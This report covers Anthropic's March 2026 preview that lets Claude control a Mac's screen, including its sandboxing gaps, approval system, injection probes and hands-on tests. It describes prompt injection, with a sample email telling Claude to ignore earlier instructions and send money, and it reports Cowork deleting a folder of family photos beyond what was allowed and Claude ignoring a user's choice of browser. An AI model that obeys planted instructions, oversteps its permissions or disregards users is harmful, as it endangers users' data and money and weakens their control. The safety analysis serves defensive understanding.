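# Risks of letting Claude Cowork control a Mac: the March 2026 research preview

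## What the March 2026 preview allowed Claude to do on a Mac

Claude is an artificial intelligence model that the American company Anthropic offers by subscription. In its simplest form, it is a chatbot that answers typed questions. On 23 March 2026, Anthropic gave paying subscribers a way to let Claude operate their Macs. Claude could look at the screen, move the pointer, click, scroll and type, so it could use most of the programs that the owner could. Anthropic calls this computer use, though screen control is a plainer name.

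Anthropic released the feature as a research preview, an early version that it admits is unfinished. Its launch post, *Put Claude to work on your computer* (2026), warns that complex tasks sometimes need a second try and says the company wanted to learn where the feature worked and where it fell short.

### Cowork, Claude Code and Dispatch

The March 2026 preview added screen control to two existing agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task over many steps without waiting for an instruction at each one. Claude Cowork handles general office work. If a user asks it to turn a folder of receipts into an expense report, for example, it opens the files, writes and runs any code it needs, and saves the result. According to Anthropic's *Release notes*, the first preview of Cowork reached subscribers to the Max plan on 12 January 2026 and subscribers to the cheaper Pro plan four days later.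 Claude Code is for programmers, and it edits source code, runs commands and tests the outcome.

Dispatch lets a user send tasks to Cowork or Claude Code from a phone. Anthropic began releasing it on 17 March, at first for Cowork only, and extended it to Claude Code on the day screen control came out, as VentureBeat reported. *Inside Claude Cowork*, an analysis of the desktop app by the security firm Pluto Security, describes how a message travels from the phone to Anthropic's servers, then to the app on the Mac, and then to a standing parent session, which opens a separate session for the task. Claude then sends back the outcome rather than each step, according to Anthropic's *Assign tasks from anywhere in Claude Cowork*. The Mac has to be awake with the Claude app open. Through Dispatch, Claude could already use files and connectors (direct software links to services such as Gmail). Screen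 control let it operate applications too, so a person on a train could have Claude click through a program on a Mac at home.

According to VentureBeat, the preview was open to Pro subscribers, who paid from $17 a month, and Max subscribers, who paid $100 or $200. It worked only on macOS. Anthropic has since edited its launch post, which still carries the March date but now lists Windows too. The Tech Outlook's *Anthropic's Claude can now use your computer to finish tasks* (2026) includes a copy of the company's announcement on X, which gives the original macOS limit.

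The launch demonstration gives an idea of the errands Anthropic had in mind. Claude receives a text message from a phone, exports a presentation as a PDF, captures a picture of a web page still under development and processes a batch of images in a photo editor, according to iClarified's *Claude Can Now Control Your Mac Using Your Mouse, Keyboard, and Screen* (2026). For programmers, Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer from the CLI* has a more technical example: Claude writes a small Mac application, opens it, and clicks through every control to find out whether it works. (CLI stands for command-line interface, the text window in which many programmers run Claude Code.)

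*Claude Code and Cowork now let Anthropic's AI take control* (The Decoder, 2026) reports that part of the technology came from Vercept AI, a start-up that Anthropic had bought. *Anthropic's Claude gets computer use capabilities in preview* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) instead links the feature to OpenClaw, a popular open-source framework for agents. That link was a guess, and SiliconANGLE acknowledged that Anthropic had not confirmed it.

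### Connector, browser, screen

Claude controls applications through the screen only as a last resort. Suppose a user wants a summary of the week's messages in Slack, a workplace chat service. If the user has set up the Slack connector, Claude uses it to retrieve the messages as text. Without a connector, Claude tries the browser. If that fails, it opens the Slack application and scrolls through the conversation as a person would. Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork* says that the connector takes seconds, while using the screen "takes much longer and is more error-prone".

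At launch in March, the browser step meant the user's own Chrome, which Claude operated through an extension. Cowork now has a browser built into the Claude app, with Chrome as the alternative. Claude Code can also type commands, so it tries a connector first, then a command, then Chrome, and then the screen.

Anthropic justifies this order by precision and speed, but it also matters for safety. A connector provides a fixed set of operations on one service. A Slack connector, for example, may read and post messages but cannot open the user's tax return. When Claude controls the screen, it can use whatever the applications there offer, including every menu item meant for a human user. Screen control is also the only way for Claude to use programs that have no connector, such as a company's internal dashboard or old accounting software, and Anthropic recommends it for these programs.

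Claude chooses how to carry out a task, but it must ask before it uses a new application. A failure in Cowork therefore does not necessarily involve screen control. An agent could delete the wrong file through a command, or follow instructions on a malicious web page in Chrome, without using the pointer.

### How Claude works from screenshots

When Claude does use the screen, it works from screenshots. To export a presentation as a PDF, for example, the Claude app captures the screen and sends the screenshot to the model. Claude identifies what it shows, perhaps an open slide deck with a File menu above it, and chooses an action, such as clicking that menu. The app performs the click and takes another screenshot, which Claude uses to check that the menu has opened and to look for the export command. The cycle repeats until the PDF exists or Claude gives up.

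In Claude Code, macOS requires the user to grant two separate permissions. Screen Recording lets Claude see the screen, and Accessibility lets it click, type and scroll. Anthropic advertised the feature as needing no setup, but that is true only after the user has switched it on and granted both permissions.

Claude Code shrinks screenshots before sending them to the model. On a 16-inch MacBook Pro, according to Anthropic, it reduces a 3456×2234-pixel capture to roughly 1372×887. Each side shrinks to about 40% of its length, so a letter 20 pixels tall in the capture becomes 8 pixels tall. Large buttons remain easy to recognize, but small figures in a crowded spreadsheet may become unreadable. Users cannot change the target size, and Anthropic advises them to enlarge text inside the application if Claude cannot read it.

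Working from screenshots has other drawbacks. Claude can't see what changes after one screenshot until it takes the next. Every step also needs a new screenshot and a new decision, which makes the work slow. iClarified reported that Felix Rieseberg, an engineering lead at Anthropic, cautioned at the launch that Claude moved more slowly and deliberately than a person. Claude also sees anything visible on the screen when it takes a screenshot, including private information.

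### The live desktop and the virtual machine

Most of the risk in screen control depends on where Claude's actions take effect. Cowork did its ordinary work behind a strong barrier, a virtual machine, which is a simulated computer running inside the real one. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes the first version. The virtual machine had its own Linux operating system and its own files. On the Mac, it could access only the folder the user had chosen and a folder of Claude's settings. Passwords and keys stayed outside, in the Mac's keychain. If Claude ran a script that deleted every file it could find, the user would lose the contents of the chosen folder but keep the rest of the Mac's files.

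Anthropic later moved the agent loop, the part that talks to the model and decides on the next step, out of the virtual machine and onto the Mac itself, because Cowork had been unusable when the virtual machine failed to start. Code that Claude wrote still ran in the virtual machine. According to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview*, tasks on the user's own computer run shell commands and code in the virtual machine, while the app reads and writes files in connected folders directly, subject to its own permission checks.

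The barrier also covered the network. When Pluto Security had the agent try to contact outside addresses from inside the virtual machine, the system blocked the connection. A request for a web page through the agent's fetching tool also failed, because the address was not on an approved list. These limits did not apply to Chrome, the second step in Claude's order of tools. There, Claude worked outside the virtual machine, in the user's own browser on the Mac, with the user's logins.

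Screen control operates outside Cowork's virtual machine. Pluto Security preserved Anthropic's earlier wording, which told users that "Claude is interacting with your actual desktop and apps", and VentureBeat reported the same point on launch day. Anthropic's current help page also states that there is no sandbox between Claude and the user's applications. A sandbox is any enforced boundary on what software can reach, such as a virtual machine. A script inside Cowork's virtual machine cannot press Send in the Mac's mail program. With screen control and the user's approval for that program, Claude can press it, and the message leaves from the user's own account. The approval decides which applications Claude may enter, but Claude works in the real application rather than a copy.

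Some coverage wrongly described screen control as sandboxed. VibeCodeHQ, a small website, explained the feature under the heading "The Sandbox" and described a Linux virtual machine with strict network controls. That reasonably describes how Cowork ran code, but screen control acts outside the virtual machine. The mistake may have come from applying Anthropic's January introduction of Cowork, which said it ran "locally on your computer in an isolated VM", to the March feature. VibeCodeHQ also said that nothing goes to Anthropic's servers when Claude uses the computer, but Claude Code sends its screenshots to the model, which does not run on the Mac.

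### Prompt injection

The missing barrier matters more when someone else is trying to steer Claude than when Claude makes a mistake of its own. An attacker can try to steer Claude through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in content that Claude will read, in the hope that Claude will follow them. Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely* gives the example of a user who asks Claude to summarise some emails. One email is from an attacker and tells Claude to ignore all earlier instructions and transfer $1000 to a certain account. Claude receives both the user's request and the attacker's message as text and has to judge which to obey, so the attack succeeds if Claude judges wrongly.

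Anthropic names two conditions that must both hold. Claude must be able to read material from outside the user's trust boundary (the set of sources the user controls and considers safe), and it must be able to take actions that could harm the user. If an agent reads a stranger's email but can't access money or send mail, it can do little worse than produce a misleading summary. A stranger has no way to give instructions to an agent that can move money but reads only what its owner wrote.

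Anthropic is not quite consistent about how firm this rule is. It calls both conditions necessary, but then says that attacks become "more difficult" if one is absent, which is a weaker claim. The weaker claim is the safer guide because trusted channels can carry untrusted text. For example, the company's engineers write in their account of containment that a connector to GitHub, where programmers share code, may pass every security check and still deliver a document containing planted instructions.

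Screen control usually lets Claude both read untrusted material and act on the computer. Anthropic classifies taking a screenshot as a read tool and clicking on the screen as a write tool, and turning on screen control enables both. The untrusted material can be a web page, chat message, shared document or image that is on the screen when Claude takes a screenshot. Pluto Security found that Claude's text-reading tool for Chrome discards most text that a human visitor could not see, which blocks one common way of hiding instructions. But Claude also reads words in images, so an attacker can still try to put the instructions there.

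Accidental harm requires only the second condition. If Claude misreads a label and clicks the wrong button in a live application, the damage is the same as if someone had intended it.

### Changes since the launch

Anthropic has altered the feature and the products around it several times since March, so a description of either needs a date.

| Date in 2026 | Change | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 23 March | Screen control reaches Pro and Max subscribers on macOS | Anthropic |
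| 3 April | The feature comes to Windows | The Decoder |
| 9 April | Cowork itself leaves preview and becomes generally available on macOS and Windows | Anthropic |
| 7 July | Cowork begins to reach the web and phones, with tasks running on Anthropic's servers | Anthropic |

*Here's how both Claude and you can use the same computer simultaneously* (Android Authority, 3 September 2026) reports that Claude can work on a Mac in background windows while the user does something else. The first version took over the pointer and keyboard. Background work is now the default on macOS 15 or later, and Claude asks before it takes the full screen. Users can restore the older behaviour in the settings.

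A larger change followed on 6 October, when Anthropic moved new Cowork tasks on Pro and Max plans to its own servers. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on web, desktop, and mobile*, these subscribers cannot switch back, although tasks already under way on a Mac may finish there. Another Anthropic help page, *What to expect with Claude Cowork in the cloud*, still describes a switch between the two. For new tasks, the agent loop and the code that Claude writes now run in a temporary sandbox at Anthropic, which also changes where the user's data goes. Screen control still has to happen on the user's own machine, through the desktop app, which must be open. As in March, Claude's code runs in isolation while its clicks affect the live desktop, but the code for new tasks no longer runs on the Mac.

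Anthropic labels the feature inconsistently. In November 2026 it called screen control a beta on its Cowork help page, as Android Authority had in September, but it still uses "research preview" in the launch post and the documentation for Claude Code in the terminal. Anthropic also gives conflicting information about who can use the feature. It tells business customers on its Team and Enterprise plans on one page that they have no access, and on another that a beta is gradually reaching their organisations.

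## Anthropic's warnings, restrictions and safeguards

Anthropic has warned users about screen control since launch day. In the launch post, it called the technology "still early" compared with Claude's ability to write code or work with text. It added that Claude can make mistakes and that threats keep changing while the company improves its defences. The post has since been edited, but this passage matches what SiliconANGLE quoted on launch day. Anthropic advises users to start with applications they trust and to avoid using the feature with sensitive data.

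Anthropic trained the model and wrote the app, so it knows the system better than any outsider, but it also sells the subscriptions. Its admissions of weakness deserve more trust than its reassurances, because admitting weakness can put customers off. However, a warning also protects the company if something goes wrong later. Press reports from the launch week are the best guide to the rules that applied at the start.

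### Uses that Anthropic advises against

According to VentureBeat, the help page at launch warned users not to use screen control to manage financial accounts, handle legal documents, process medical information or work in apps that contain other people's personal information. Anthropic keeps all four warnings on the current page. It also tells users not to give Claude access to banking, healthcare or government apps, and its safety guide suggests blocking dating apps as well.

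VentureBeat reported that Anthropic also advised against using Cowork, with or without screen control, for work that falls under HIPAA (the US law on the privacy of health records), FedRAMP (the security programme for cloud services that the US government buys) or the rules for financial institutions.

Mail programs, chat apps, address books and calendars are full of other people's information, so the warning about such information, read literally, rules out most of the programs that people use to communicate. It also rules out many of the internal dashboards and specialised work tools for which Anthropic recommends screen control on the same page, since these often hold customer records. Anthropic does not say how to decide which of them are acceptable.

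The advice on money applies specifically to screen control. On 5 November 2026, according to its release notes, Anthropic began offering American subscribers a beta called Personal Finance, which links bank, credit card, loan and investment accounts to Claude. Users can see their balances and ask questions about their spending. This is compatible with the older warning, because a link that supplies figures carries less risk than letting Claude control a bank's own app, where it could transfer money.

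Most of these are recommendations that users can ignore. Anthropic itself blocks a few kinds of app, but a user who wants Claude to fill in a medical form can approve the app and let Claude start.

### Switching the feature on

Screen control is off by default, and desktop app users can turn it on in the settings. If a task needs screen control while it is off, Claude tells the user that it could do the task with the setting enabled. Screen control came to the terminal version of Claude Code in the week of 30 March, a week after the desktop version, according to Anthropic's *Week 14 · March 30* (2026). Terminal users enable it separately for each project, and it stays enabled for that project. The default protects people who never wanted the feature, but not those who turned it on for one task and forgot about it.

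Users must also grant two macOS permissions, Accessibility and Screen Recording. These do not limit which applications Claude can click in or view, so Anthropic's own software must keep Claude out of unapproved ones. In the terminal version, Anthropic tells users to check that their terminal application appears in the Mac's Screen Recording list, so they are granting that permission to the terminal program and not to Claude alone.

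### Approval by application

Per-app approval is the user's main control during a task. The first time Claude needs an application in a session, a prompt lets the user allow it for that session or deny it. In the terminal version, the prompt lists the applications Claude needs, any extra permissions such as clipboard access, and the number of other applications Claude will hide while it works. Claude can request several applications at once. Approval normally lasts until the session ends, but it expires sooner in Claude Code tasks started through Dispatch.

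The desktop prompt also shows how much control Claude will get. Anthropic's *Desktop application*, the reference guide to Claude Code in the desktop app, sets out three levels:

| Level | What Claude can do | Which applications |
|---|---|---|
| View only | Look at the application, without clicking or typing in it | Trading platforms and web browsers |
| Click only | Work with the pointer alone; the keyboard is off limits | Code editors and terminals |
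| Full control | Use pointer and keyboard freely | Everything else |

VentureBeat described the approvals in its launch report but not these levels, so Anthropic may have added them later.

The two lower levels push Claude towards better tools. If it cannot click in a browser window, it has to use the Chrome extension, which works under separate rules. If it cannot type in a terminal, it has to run commands through Claude Code's command tool, which can run inside a sandbox.

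Most applications, however, fall under "everything else", which by Anthropic's table includes mail programs, chat apps, password managers and accounting software. An application's category determines Claude's level of access, and users cannot change it. A user cannot, for example, let Claude read figures in an accounting program without also letting it alter them.

The prompt shows an extra warning for some applications. For terminals and code editors, the warning is "Equivalent to shell access", which means that Claude could run any command the user could. For Finder, the Mac's file manager, the warning is that it can read or write any file, and for System Settings, that it can change the system's settings. Anthropic does not block these applications but lets the user decide whether the task justifies the access.

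Claude needs approval to use Finder even to click the desktop or the Dock, the row of icons for opening applications. A user who only wants Claude to click an icon there must therefore approve a program that can reach every file.

The terminal warning is strong even though Claude cannot type in a terminal at the click-only level. Claude can still start a program by clicking an editor's Run button, or insert text without a key press by choosing Paste from a menu. This would explain the strong warning, although Anthropic does not spell it out.

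The warnings depend on what an application can technically do, not on how sensitive its contents are. Anthropic's list for extra warnings does not include payroll programs or folders of private messages in chat apps.

### An example: copying invoice figures

Suppose the owner of a small firm keeps invoices in an old accounting program on a Mac. The program has no connector. The owner wants the October totals in a spreadsheet that is open in Numbers, Apple's spreadsheet application. (If the spreadsheet were in a folder connected to Cowork, Claude could edit the file directly and would not need the screen for that half of the job.)

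The owner types the request, and Claude asks for access to both applications together. The prompt lists them and shows that Claude will have full control of each. It may also include a request for clipboard access. No extra warning appears, because neither program is a terminal, a code editor, Finder or System Settings. The owner allows both for the session.

Claude needs no further approval for the job. It opens the first invoice, reads the total from a screenshot, switches to Numbers, types the figure into a cell and goes back for the next invoice. With forty invoices, it may click and type several hundred times.

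The same approval covers every other command in the two programs. Claude could overwrite September's column by mistake, mark an unpaid invoice as paid, or press a button that emails a payment reminder to a customer. None of these actions involves a new application, so none triggers a new prompt. Claude might still stop and ask, because Anthropic trains it to be careful, but the approval system does not require it to.

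If Claude clicks a payment link in an invoice, the page can open in Chrome even if the owner never approved that app. Anthropic describes nearly the same case, with a link in an email, and says it can keep Claude from seeing the Chrome window but cannot stop the link from opening.

Hiding the window makes it harder for Claude to do anything else in it. But Chrome has already loaded the page, possibly with the owner logged in, and some links, such as those that confirm a subscription, take effect as soon as they open. A web address can also carry information to whoever runs the site. An attacker who got Claude to click a prepared link could gain something even if Claude never saw the result.

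Copying totals also comes close to the uses that Anthropic's help page discourages. It is not the same as managing a financial account, but the accounting program holds customers' names, addresses and debts.

### Denied apps, hidden windows and the Esc key

Users of the desktop app can list applications that Claude may never use. The app then refuses any request for them without showing a prompt, so users can't approve one by accident during a task. The terminal version does not have this list yet.

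The list of denied applications has the same gap as the approvals. In its desktop guide, Anthropic warns that Claude may still affect a denied application indirectly, through what it does in an allowed one. If the owner in the example had put Chrome on the list, Claude could not have operated Chrome, but clicking the invoice link in the accounting program could still have opened the payment page there.

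Anthropic also blocks some applications by default, including investment and trading platforms and cryptocurrency apps. It does not mention banking or healthcare apps in its short description of the blocked apps, although elsewhere on the page it tells users not to give Claude access to them. Users can make sure that Claude cannot open a bank's app by adding it to the list of blocked apps by hand.

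While Claude controls the screen, Claude Code hides other windows so that Claude interacts only with approved applications. It restores those windows afterwards. The terminal version keeps its own window visible so the user can follow the work, but leaves it out of the screenshots, so Claude never reads its own output or the approval prompts on the screen. Hiding windows reduces stray clicks and accidental reading, but it does not make an approved application safer. A harmful message in the mail program Claude is using, for example, stays in view.

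On recent versions of macOS, Cowork now uses a background mode in which Claude asks to take over the full screen only once per session, the first time a task needs it.

The user can stop Claude at any moment. In the terminal version, a notification appears the first time Claude uses the computer in each turn, with a reminder that the Esc key stops it. Esc works from any application, and Claude Code intercepts the key press so that an injected instruction cannot use it to close a dialog box. Only one Claude session can control the computer at a time.

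Pressing Esc stops Claude but doesn't reverse what it has already done, such as emailing a payment reminder. It also helps only if someone at the keyboard notices the problem in time. For tasks sent from a phone, Anthropic warns that a bad instruction could lead to actions that are "difficult or impossible to undo".

### Scanning the model's activity

The safeguards described so far limit where Claude can act. Anthropic uses two others to stop it from acting on an attacker's instructions. One relies on activations, the long lists of numbers that a language model computes as it processes text or an image and uses to produce its next output. In the launch post, Anthropic says its system automatically scans these activations for signs of prompt injection while Claude uses a computer.

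A common tool for detecting prompt injections is a probe, a small program that classifies a model's activations as suspicious or harmless. Developers train it on activations from conversations with and without an attack. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) notes that a probe adds little computation because the model already computes the activations. The paper also reports that Anthropic runs such probes on tool results in many of its products.

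The paper gives reason for caution about probes in general. Earlier work had found that probes could separate attacked from harmless moments with a score of 0.93 to 0.98. The score is the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen attack above a randomly chosen harmless moment, so guessing would give 0.5. But in the new experiments, on six agents that work with text, simple facts about a conversation, mostly how far along it was, scored 0.91 to 0.98 without using the model's activations. This happened because the attacks in the test data tended to come at different points in the conversation from the harmless examples.

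In the researchers' experiments, probes trained in the standard way wrongly flagged most of the harmless cases that closely resembled attacks. The experiments did not test the scanner that protects screen control, and Anthropic may train its own probes on better examples. But the results show that a high score on a standard test is weak evidence of a good detector. The launch post gives no figures for the attacks the scan catches or for its false alarms.

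It is also unclear what happens after an injection is detected. Anthropic says in its Claude Code documentation that Claude "flags" possible injections, which could mean that it stops or only that it tells the user.

### Training Claude to avoid risky actions

The other safeguard is reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for the behaviour its developers want. Anthropic shows Claude simulated web pages that contain planted instructions, some written to sound urgent or official, and rewards it for recognising the instructions and refusing to follow them. Anthropic describes this work in connection with browser agents, and says that no browser agent is immune to prompt injection.

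Anthropic also trains Claude to avoid certain actions, no matter who asks for them. The help page has two overlapping lists. The first covers transferring funds, modifying or deleting files, and handling sensitive data. The second covers trading stocks or making investments, entering sensitive data, and collecting images of faces. The second list dates back to the week of the launch, when heise online's *Claude's Computer Use is coming to Cowork and Code* reported it, along with the caution that Claude may fail to detect some attacks.

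These cannot all be strict prohibitions, because changing files is much of what people want an agent for. In the invoice example, Claude would fail if it refused to alter the spreadsheet. Training can only make Claude less likely to make changes that look risky or go beyond the request, and Claude has to judge which changes those are. That judgement may be wrong if Claude misreads the screen or is misled by a planted instruction.

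Anthropic has told users since launch that these guardrails "aren't absolute", and it now adds that users should not rely on them in place of blocking sensitive apps. Training makes a bad action less likely, whereas blocking an app removes Claude's direct access to it.

### Where Anthropic contradicts itself

The most misleading statement in Anthropic's launch post is that Claude would scroll, click and explore, "always asking for your explicit permission first". In the product, one approval covers any number of clicks. This matches only the narrower promise Anthropic made a paragraph later, that Claude would always ask before accessing new applications.

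News reports differed on when Claude asks for permission. Engadget's *Claude Code and Cowork can now use your computer* said that Claude should ask before taking "these actions", meaning steps such as opening files and using the browser. heise online wrote that Claude always asks before computer use begins. SiliconANGLE correctly reported that Claude asks before it uses a new application. Someone who had read only Engadget could reasonably expect Claude to ask before each important step, and would have less reason to watch the screen.

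Anthropic's advice to software developers is stricter than the safeguards in its own consumer product. In older documentation for companies that build their own computer-use agents, Anthropic recommends that a person confirm any decision with meaningful real-world consequences, including financial transactions and accepting terms of service. It also recommends keeping Claude away from sensitive data and limiting it to a list of approved websites. The March preview put Claude on the user's everyday desktop and asked the user to approve each application. Asking for confirmation before each payment or message would have matched the developer advice more closely, but it would have interrupted users more often.

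Anthropic's description of the checks on single actions is also confusing. The Claude Code documentation says that Claude checks each action, while the Cowork safety guide says that screen control works "without the permission checks that gate other Cowork tools". Both can be true if Claude reviews each action itself without asking the user. Self-review is weaker protection than asking the user, because an attacker who has misled Claude may also mislead it during the review. The "Action review" entry on the Cowork help page lists the injection scan, the approval of new applications and the user's ability to stop Claude, but not the approval of single clicks.

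Anthropic promises that Cowork always asks before it permanently deletes files, in every permission mode, but it also says that screen control does not pass through the checks that apply to file operations. It does not say whether the deletion prompt would appear if Claude had approval for Finder and clicked the command to empty the Trash, which permanently deletes the files. Until Anthropic clarifies this, it is safer to assume that the promise covers Cowork's file tools and may not cover clicks.

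Anthropic says on the Cowork help page that it blocks investment and trading platforms by default, as VentureBeat also reported at launch, but its Claude Code guide lists trading platforms as view only. Claude should have no access to a blocked app. With a view-only app, it cannot place an order but can see the user's holdings in a screenshot. Cowork and Claude Code may apply different rules, or one of the pages may be out of date. To block trading software in the desktop app in either case, users can add it to the list of denied apps.

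### Who is responsible for Claude's actions

Anthropic writes in its safety guide that users "remain responsible for all actions taken by Claude" on their behalf. The actions listed include messages, purchases, changes to data and anything Claude does through computer use on the desktop and in the user's apps.

Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) took effect on 8 October 2025, more than five months before the preview. They define "Actions" as steps that the service takes for a user, such as operating software, and make the user responsible for all of them. Users also accept that actions may contain errors or have results they did not intend, and that they should not rely on an action without checking it independently. The owner with forty invoices would therefore have to compare forty totals with the originals, which would use up some of the time that Claude saved. A separate clause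 forbids relying on Claude's actions to buy or sell securities.

The terms leave some doubt about who is responsible when an attacker causes Claude's action. If Claude makes a payment because of a planted instruction, it is hardly acting on the user's behalf in the ordinary sense. But Anthropic also makes users responsible for all activity under their accounts, which is broad enough to include such a payment.

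Anthropic's contract offers the service "as is", without warranties, and caps the company's total liability at $100 or the amount the user paid in the previous six months, whichever is greater. At the subscription prices VentureBeat reported in March, six months cost $102 on the cheapest Pro plan and $1,200 on the most expensive Max plan. A single mistaken bank transfer could exceed either sum. These limits apply only as far as the law allows, and some jurisdictions do not let companies exclude liability in this way. Users also agree to cover Anthropic's losses and legal costs if their use of Claude's actions leads to a claim against the company.

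## Hands-on tests and reported mistakes

Users are responsible for what Claude does, so they need to know how often it goes wrong. After the launch, the claim that it works about half the time spread widely. That figure comes from one reviewer, John Voorhees, who tried 13 tasks and published the results in MacStories' *Hands-On with Claude Dispatch for Cowork*.

### The MacStories test

Voorhees paired an iPhone with a Mac Studio and sent Claude requests from the phone. Six worked, one worked partly and six failed. The results look less like a coin toss when sorted by what Claude had to reach:

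| What Claude had to reach | Worked | Partly worked | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files and earlier results | Find a screenshot containing certain words; show it again later | Find screenshots of the Shortcuts app | None |
| Notion, Todoist and email | Summarise the latest Notion note; list the day's notes; add a web address to Notion; summarise the latest email | None | List unfinished Todoist tasks |
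| Other applications on the Mac | None | None | Open Shortcuts; send a screenshot by iMessage; list Terminal sessions; show a food order open in Safari; fetch the address of the Safari page |

Claude partly succeeded when Voorhees asked for screenshots of Shortcuts, Apple's program for automating tasks. Claude found images with "shortcuts" in the file name. The request to Todoist, a to-do list service, ended in an authorization error.

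All five tasks in the last row failed, probably because Claude could not access those applications. Voorhees was testing what he called a "sandboxed Cowork session", and code in Cowork's virtual machine cannot operate Safari or Messages on the Mac. For the Safari address, Claude suggested AppleScript, Apple's language for controlling Mac programs, but that also failed.

Voorhees ran the test on the day Dispatch came out, about a week before Anthropic released screen control, which was designed to give Claude the access it lacked. His results therefore don't measure how well screen control works. With it, Claude might have completed some of the five tasks, or it might have made new mistakes, such as clicking the wrong button.

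### How the result became a verdict on screen control

VentureBeat put Voorhees's test under a subheading that said Claude's computer use "works about half the time". The text correctly called the test an evaluation of Dispatch, but dated it to "the same day as the announcement" in an article about the release of screen control, so most readers would have assumed that Voorhees had tried the new feature. Machine Brief's *Anthropic's Claude Now Controls Your Mac* went further and attributed success rates of roughly 50% to Anthropic's own "controlled testing scenarios", but Anthropic's launch post gives no success rate.

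VentureBeat also concluded that the feature struggled with complex, multi-step tasks. The MacStories results are poor evidence for that, since opening Shortcuts is a very simple task.

Thirteen tasks are too few to give a precise success rate, even for Dispatch. It succeeded on six of them, or 46%. If Voorhees had drawn his tasks at random from everything people ask of Dispatch, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 23% to 71%. A 95% confidence interval comes from a method that captures the true rate in about 95 of 100 such samples. Narrowing the margin to ten percentage points either way would take about a hundred tasks.

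But Voorhees chose the tasks rather than sampling them at random, and a reviewer of a new product has good reason to look for its limits. A reviewer could have reported anything from near-perfect results, by asking only for summaries of Notion notes, to total failure, by asking only about Safari.

In a later article, *I used Claude's new Dispatch feature for a month*, Gioino (2026) describes a trial for Fortune on a spare laptop. Her successes include the same three Notion tasks, a summary of the latest email and the retrieval of an earlier screenshot. Her failures include opening Shortcuts and sending a screenshot outside the Claude app. Because this list closely matches Voorhees's, and Fortune discloses that its journalists used generative AI as a research tool for the story, it is safer not to count the article as a second, independent test.

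Gioino also says she sometimes went to the downloads folder and found the file she needed in seconds, while Dispatch was still having trouble.

### Trials of screen control

The most detailed early trial of screen control itself is Everyday AI's *Ep 746* (2026), a podcast episode from 1 April. During a live broadcast, its host, Jordan Wilson, used his phone to give Claude a task on his Mac. Claude had to open Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, and find the command that starts a timer app Wilson was developing. It then had to run the command, click through several of the app's screens, and send Codex one suggestion for improving the app.

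Claude did all of this and suggested marking overdue items in red and items due that day in orange. Wilson had tried the task beforehand and chose it because he expected it to work. The demonstration shows that Claude could complete a task across several programs, but not how often it would succeed at an unfamiliar task.

When Wilson told Claude to work in Comet or Atlas, two browsers with built-in AI, it opened the browser he had named but did the task in Chrome. Claude had its own extension in Chrome, and Anthropic's order of tools puts Chrome ahead of controlling the screen. Still, Claude had ignored an explicit instruction, which could matter if the user were logged in to a work account in one browser and a private account in the other.

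He also had to approve applications again on every run, which made overnight schedules impractical. He considered this a fault, although Anthropic documents that approvals normally end with the session. Claude was slow and had trouble with web browsing and multiple monitors. Because results varied, Everyday AI advised listeners to run even simple tasks two or three times and log every failure.

In *I Let Claude Use My Computer for 2 Days*, Cupareanu (2026) tested a task closer to ordinary office work. She asked for a spreadsheet of 10 to 15 recent posts about Claude's computer use from each of X, Reddit and LinkedIn, with a summary, link and engagement figures for each post. Claude returned 44 posts in about ten minutes. It included engagement figures for LinkedIn but not for X or Reddit, and she did not know why.

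She was pleased with the result, since this research usually takes her at least an hour. But she does not mention checking the summaries against the posts, and a wrong summary is harder to notice than a blank column. The trial also may not have tested clicking on the screen, because all three services are websites and Claude may have read them through its Chrome extension. To tell the difference, Wilson suggested looking for the orange outline that appears on the display when Claude is controlling the screen.

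Other reviewers were enthusiastic but gave less detail. Tom's Guide's *I tried Claude's new Cowork feature* describes a task sent from a phone and finished before the reviewer returned to her laptop, but does not identify the task. She doubted the feature was worth using if she had to check all the work afterwards. Briefly's *I let Claude AI control my Mac, and it worked flawlessly* reports that ZDNET found "only two minor issues".

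A single successful attempt is weak evidence of reliability. By the calculation used for the MacStories test, it is compatible with a true success rate from about 21% to 100%. Reviewers also tend to publish their best demonstration, as Wilson openly did.

These trials are also becoming dated. Anthropic called its latest models a significant step forward in computer use in *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* (2026), published in May. Wilson's complaint that Claude took over his mouse and screen is mostly out of date now that Claude can work in the background. Android Authority reported that if Claude needs the keyboard, it waits for the user to stop typing.

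### Accidents with Cowork's file access

Cowork had been handling files for more than two months before it could control the screen, and early reviews were mixed. WIRED found in January that Cowork "worked fairly well", according to Briefly's *Anthropic's Claude Cowork Is an AI Agent That Actually Works*. Tech Brew (2026) complained that nearly every step triggered a permission request.

Some failures simply stopped the work. In *What Claude Cowork Actually Does*, Toback describes a trial at Duke University in February. Cowork extracted the data from a purchasing receipt as he had asked. Later, the internet connection dropped for a couple of minutes and the app hung. Restarting the app and then the computer did not help, so he had to clear the app's stored data. He suspected that the virtual machine on his Mac had kept running while the model on Anthropic's servers lost track of the task.

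The October move to Anthropic's servers ended that arrangement for new tasks on Pro and Max plans. Claude can now keep working while the user's computer is off, unless a task needs screen control (Legouge, 2026, *Cowork, l'agent de Claude quitte votre PC*).

In February, Nick Davidov, a venture capitalist in the San Francisco Bay Area, asked Cowork to organise his wife's desktop and allowed it to delete temporary Office files. According to NDTV's *I Nearly Had A Heart Attack*, it instead deleted a folder of more than 15,000 family photos spanning 15 years.

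Landymore's *Blundering Husband Asks Claude AI to "Organize" Wife's PC* quotes Claude's explanation from a screenshot that Davidov posted. Claude's script had run `rm -rf`, which deletes a folder and everything in it without asking for confirmation. Claude had believed the folder was a separate, empty one.

The command bypasses the Mac's Trash, so the photos did not go there. Davidov tried Apple's Time Machine backup program and ordinary disk recovery, but neither worked. Apple's support staff then told him about an iCloud feature that keeps deleted files for 30 days, and he used it to restore the photos.

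Screen control played no part in this incident. The AI Incident Database's *Claude Cowork Allegedly Deleted Folder Containing 15 Years of Family Photos* dates it to 7 February, more than six weeks before Anthropic released the feature. "Allegedly" is appropriate because the published accounts all go back to Davidov's own posts, but his story is specific and the screenshot supports it.

The case also shows that a sandbox such as Cowork's virtual machine cannot protect files that the task requires Claude to change. The virtual machine could keep Claude's code out of folders the user had not shared, but the photos were evidently within the area Davidov had asked Claude to tidy.

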